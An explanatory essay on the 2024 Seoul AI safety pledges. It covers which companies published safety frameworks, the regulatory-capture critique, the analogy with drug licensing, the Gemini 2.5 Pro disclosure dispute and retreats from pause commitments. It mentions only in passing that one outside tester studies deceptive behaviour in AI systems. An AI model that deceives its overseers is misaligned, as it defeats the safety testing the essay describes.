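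Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the British AI safety institute access to their latest models before release. *Safety first?* (2024), which the Ada Lovelace Institute published four days before the Seoul summit, cited press reports that three of the four had not provided it for their newest models. When the safety institute did get access, it could usually only prompt a model and could not examine the training data. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough in view of this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The UK government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", and gave no date.

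Critics also cited OpenAI, which shortly before the summit had disbanded its Superalignment team, about a year after forming it. The team worked on long-term risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute recounted that the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned within hours of each other. Jamie Moles, a manager at the cyber security firm ExtraHop, called the team's closure "a complete contradiction" of the pledges. The closure showed how quickly a company could rearrange its safety work without asking anyone outside. But it hardly breached the pledges, since they do not require a company to keep a particular team, and OpenAI set up a new safety committee later that month.

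Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times (2024) that company pledges would not solve such an enormous problem. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, one of the signatories, had asked everyone he met at the summit what safety meant to them and had received a different answer from each. He doubted that companies would reach a consensus by themselves, or that it would be the correct one if they did.

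Others in industry thought it was too early to legislate. Moles disliked the pledges but trusted politicians even less to regulate long-term problems they did not fully understand. He wanted the technology to develop further first, and companies to show publicly in the meantime when they had held back development. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade said regulation had never kept up with innovation. Rishi Sunak had similarly said after Bletchley that Britain should not "rush to regulate".

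This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date. It is weaker against Davies's proposal, because legislators can give a regulator the power to refuse approval without knowing in advance which tests matter. But the regulator would have to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself considered existing tests insufficient for that.

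The best reply to critics who wanted law is that voluntary commitments can cover companies based in different countries. Freshfields described such commitments as a long-established tool, and thought it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had joined. No single parliament has jurisdiction over the headquarters of OpenAI, Zhipu and G42. A country can, however, set conditions for selling in its own market, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain, with nearly 70 million people, do so. Britain's leverage would depend on how much a company wanted to sell there. Such a wide range of companies may also have signed partly because the pledges leave most decisions to them.

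Several supporters of the pledges did not regard them as a substitute for law. Bengio said they would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. They disagreed with Davies mostly about whether voluntary pledges should come before law. He feared that rules shaped by industry would be hard to change once governments tried to make them binding.

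### The charge of regulatory capture

Responding to the pledges, Adam Cantwell-Corn called self-regulation "a classic play by powerful industries" to hold off mandatory rules, and said it subordinated democracy to the goals of a tiny number of companies. Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute saw an element of regulatory capture. She said nobody would ask pharmaceutical laboratories to write their own rules and then make those rules voluntary.

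The text gives the critics good grounds, since companies helped to write the pledges, set their own thresholds and decide whether they have crossed them. It is harder to show that the pledges held off a law that governments would otherwise have passed. Sunak already opposed regulating quickly, and the Council of the European Union gave final approval to the binding AI Act on the day the companies signed. Cantwell-Corn himself offered another reason for governments' reluctance: powerful countries did not want to lose their technological edge to rivals. A government with that worry might avoid regulation even without lobbying.

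### The comparison with medicines

Davies, like Bello, took medicines as his model. He said that governments had legislated before they had complete evidence. They set a high bar for entering the market and let regulators decide whether a company's evidence met it, and detailed standards developed from there. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a longer study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that waiting for evidence before regulating is a mistake, because gathering it often requires regulation. The study acknowledged that drug laws had usually followed disasters. In the 1930s an elixir of sulphanilamide poisoned children and led to a new American law, and thalidomide, which caused birth defects, led to Britain's Medicines Act of 1968.

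The British history fits Davies's account less well than this suggests. After thalidomide, ministers began with a voluntary scheme. According to Hansard (1963), the parliamentary record, they argued in April 1963 that legislation would inevitably take time and that drug safety should not wait for it. Two members of the subcommittee that had recommended the scheme dissented because they thought it would not meet the need.

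The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the start of 1964. By February 1965 it had rejected ten drugs and had no evidence that anyone had marketed them, the health minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1965). In July the minister reported that five drugs appeared to have reached the market without clearance. He attributed this to misunderstandings and declined to name the makers. In its report for 1965, the committee said that its lack of legal powers had not hampered it because manufacturers had cooperated, but it still wanted a basis in law (the government's account is in Hansard's *Medicines Bill*). The 1968 Act required companies to get a licence before marketing a new drug (*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases), but it took effect only in 1971 (*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*).

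Britain ran a voluntary scheme for approving drugs for about seven years before its regulator could refuse approval by law. That precedent supports those who saw the Seoul pledges as a reasonable first step. But the 1960s scheme was stricter in one important way, because a committee outside the companies judged each drug, whereas under clause IV of the pledges each company judges its own model. Ministers in the 1960s were also already reviewing drug law with a view to legislation. The British government of 2024 accepted that AI would eventually need legislation too, but was in no hurry to introduce it.

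AI is also harder to test than a drug. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that regulators know fairly well how patients will use a medicine, while the safety of an AI system depends heavily on the product built around it and the people who use it. A small change to the product can undo a model's safety features. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that a drug regulator can check a medicine against an agreed end point, such as survival after a fixed period, but makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. These differences make a simple copy of drug licensing unworkable, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the company, because it faces the same uncertainty. The AI Now Institute also found that American drug regulation had produced much of the knowledge it needed by making companies invest in research and documentation.

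Law has not freed medicines regulation from industry capture either. Smakman and Davies reported that the British medicines regulator relies mostly on industry money, loses staff to better-paid jobs in the companies it oversees, and has a secondary duty to create a favourable environment for the industry. They cited a study of European cancer drug approvals in which companies had failed to complete 47 per cent of the required follow-up work on time. The cost of clinical trials also favours large companies, to which small developers often sell their discoveries. A licensing system for AI could easily have the same faults. But British reforms have put two patient representatives on every decision-making committee for medicines, which gives outsiders some protection that the Seoul pledges do not.

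## Whether the companies kept their promises

The companies' safety frameworks were due before the French summit opened on 10 February 2025, but the pledges did not name anyone to check them. The British AI safety institute described what the frameworks had in common but did not score them, so nonprofit organisations graded them, mainly using what the companies had put online.

### Missing and incomplete frameworks

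The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, published its assessment nine days after the deadline. Ten of the 16 companies had not publicly met every component of the promise, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The watchdog found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, even OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

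The grades reflected whether a company had a policy, how good the policy was and, where there was evidence, whether the company followed it. A poor grade therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. Meta, for example, had published a framework a week before the deadline and was still among the ten.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recorded only which companies had published safety policies. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised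 its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Little seems to have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework. In November 2025 the institute had listed Zhipu's as published, but METR's index supports the later finding. The July edition did not cover the other six.

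Publishing a framework by a fixed date was one of the few unambiguous promises made at Seoul. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute clearly broke it. IBM and Samsung could argue that they had published something, and 01.AI and MiniMax had joined only three days before the deadline. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the institute's approach penalised open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That might be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it does not explain why Mistral published none.

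Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored each of the 12 published documents on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

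Governance had the most room for improvement. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because words such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning. Most companies avoided firm commitments by using phrases like "may consider", even about pausing development.

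These percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul pledges. The criteria come from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are much more demanding than the pledges, so a company could score 18 per cent and still have complied with every clause. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, so a company that ignored its own policy would lose no points. Stelling and colleagues thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had done what it promised. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these figures describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

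### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over one of Google's models shows how hard it is to establish a breach. The main events, all in 2025, were these:

- **25 March:** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, and within days it opened the model to people who used Gemini free of charge.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests. It would publish a model card, a report on the model and its testing, when the experimental phase ended.
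- **16 April:** Google published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it meagre.
- **28 April:** A fuller version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- **29 August:** PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, released an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

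The letter relied on the promises to report publicly on a model's capabilities and risks and to explain how outsiders take part. The first draws on the openness required by clause VII and on a list of good practices outside the eight numbered clauses, and the second is clause VIII. The signatories argued that Google still had to meet its obligations for a model it called experimental when anyone could use that model. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public has access, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

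Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. It told TIME magazine that the testers included Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and three specialist organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the institute had received the model only after its public release.

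On a strict reading, Google probably did not break clause I. Google said it had assessed the risks before release, and the clause largely lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluators. Clause VII sets no deadline for a report on a particular model, and the pledges do not specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

The letter's argument was stronger on clause VIII. Google did not name its testers until five months after the release, when journalists asked about the accusation. But clause VIII has no deadline either, and it does not clearly require an explanation for every model. The critics had a good case that Google had defeated the purpose of the pledges, since a safety report is most useful to the public before or at release, but a weaker case that it had broken a specific clause.

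OpenAI had also published late, taking 22 days to issue a safety report on its Deep Research tool earlier that year. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google partly because its AI laboratory is in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments were not working and that Britain needed regulation.

### Retreats from promises to pause

Clause IV commits companies to stop if they cannot keep a model's risks within their thresholds. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own pledges to pause.

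The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. Seven outside experts did the grading, but Axios pointed out that several of them share the institute's worries about advanced AI. They worked from evidence gathered up to 3 June. The finding on pauses rests on comments by individual reviewers, so it needs checking against the companies' own policies. The evidence also varies a good deal between companies.

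Anthropic has retreated most clearly from its promises. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy included a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

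The company's main reason was competition. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a separate announcement:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
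- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
- Some of the safeguards that later models might need were beyond any single company. One was protection against theft by the most capable states, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same argument against voluntary pledges in 2024. Anthropic suggested a similar remedy, writing that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers.

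The new policy also added some checks. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. By April 2026 the policy provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its own procedures. The board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve any decision to go ahead that depends largely on a comparison with competitors.

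The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. One critic in the LessWrong web forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Anthropic explained the change in public at length, as the Seoul pledges require. But clause IV makes no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic's new position is hard to reconcile with it unless the company counts as intolerable only the risk it adds to what others are already creating.

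OpenAI kept more of its pledge but weakened it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company's April 2025 framework still provides for halting development at the highest level of capability. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models. If it does, it must say so publicly, make sure the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards stricter than its rivals'.

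In its first framework, from May 2024, Google said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The April 2026 version still requires a governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. One of the institute's reviewers judged the earlier pause commitment effectively void.

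The evidence is thinnest for Meta. In its 2025 framework, the company said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. The institute reported a reviewer's view that Meta had since backslid, but did not say which words had changed.

Stuart Russell, another reviewer, went further, saying companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the four frameworks goes that far in the institute's own summaries, and each still requires someone at the company to approve the remaining risk. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause in principle, but only if their competitors in several countries paused at the same time.

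### Evidence on clause VIII

METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not score clause VIII separately, so nobody can say how many companies have kept it. The Future of Life Institute did collect some relevant evidence, finding that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, which limited the testers' independence. OpenAI made the kind of disclosure clause VIII asks for when it admitted that external testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

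The outsiders in these accounts are mostly technical specialists. Meta invites experts to workshops on how its models might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic wants reviewers who know AI safety research well. Apollo Research, one of Google's testers, studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The assessments don't show any trade union or rights group helping to judge a company's thresholds.

Civil society has had more influence from outside the companies' procedures, producing the assessments and organising the letter about Gemini. But outside assessors depend on what companies choose to reveal. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, and the institute could not verify the answers of the other five.

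### From pledges to law

Korea has its AI Basic Act, but the laws that build most directly on safety frameworks come from the European Union and three American states. The table draws on the provisions the Future of Life Institute set out for its reviewers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the details of New York's reporting deadline and fines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date of the first Illinois audits.

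| Law | Applies from | Main duties | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Under the code, a channel for reporting incidents to the company |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | A public framework; protection for employees who report dangers |
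| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A public framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | A public framework; protection for employees; an outside check on compliance |

Signing the voluntary European code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, which comes close to clause IV. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act.

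Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires a company to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could therefore meet this requirement without publishing its framework. Civil society groups took part in the consultations on the code, alongside companies and academics, but there is no record of similar participation for the Seoul pledges.

California takes the opposite approach and relies on companies publishing their frameworks. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not set the thresholds, so a company can still write a cautious or lax framework.

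The law also may not cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and describes the policy from which it removed the pause commitment as voluntary. The compliance framework deals mainly with models that Anthropic releases to others, and under it an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage counts as large-scale harm. The voluntary policy is about much larger catastrophes.

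The Californian law would have changed the argument over Gemini, because a large developer must now publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This makes part of clause VIII a legal duty with a deadline. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still call a release experimental, but that label would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

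Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. None of the provisions the institute lists gives a union or a rights group a say in what a framework contains. A group that finds a violation in California can publish its evidence or take it to the attorney general, the only one who can sue for the fines.
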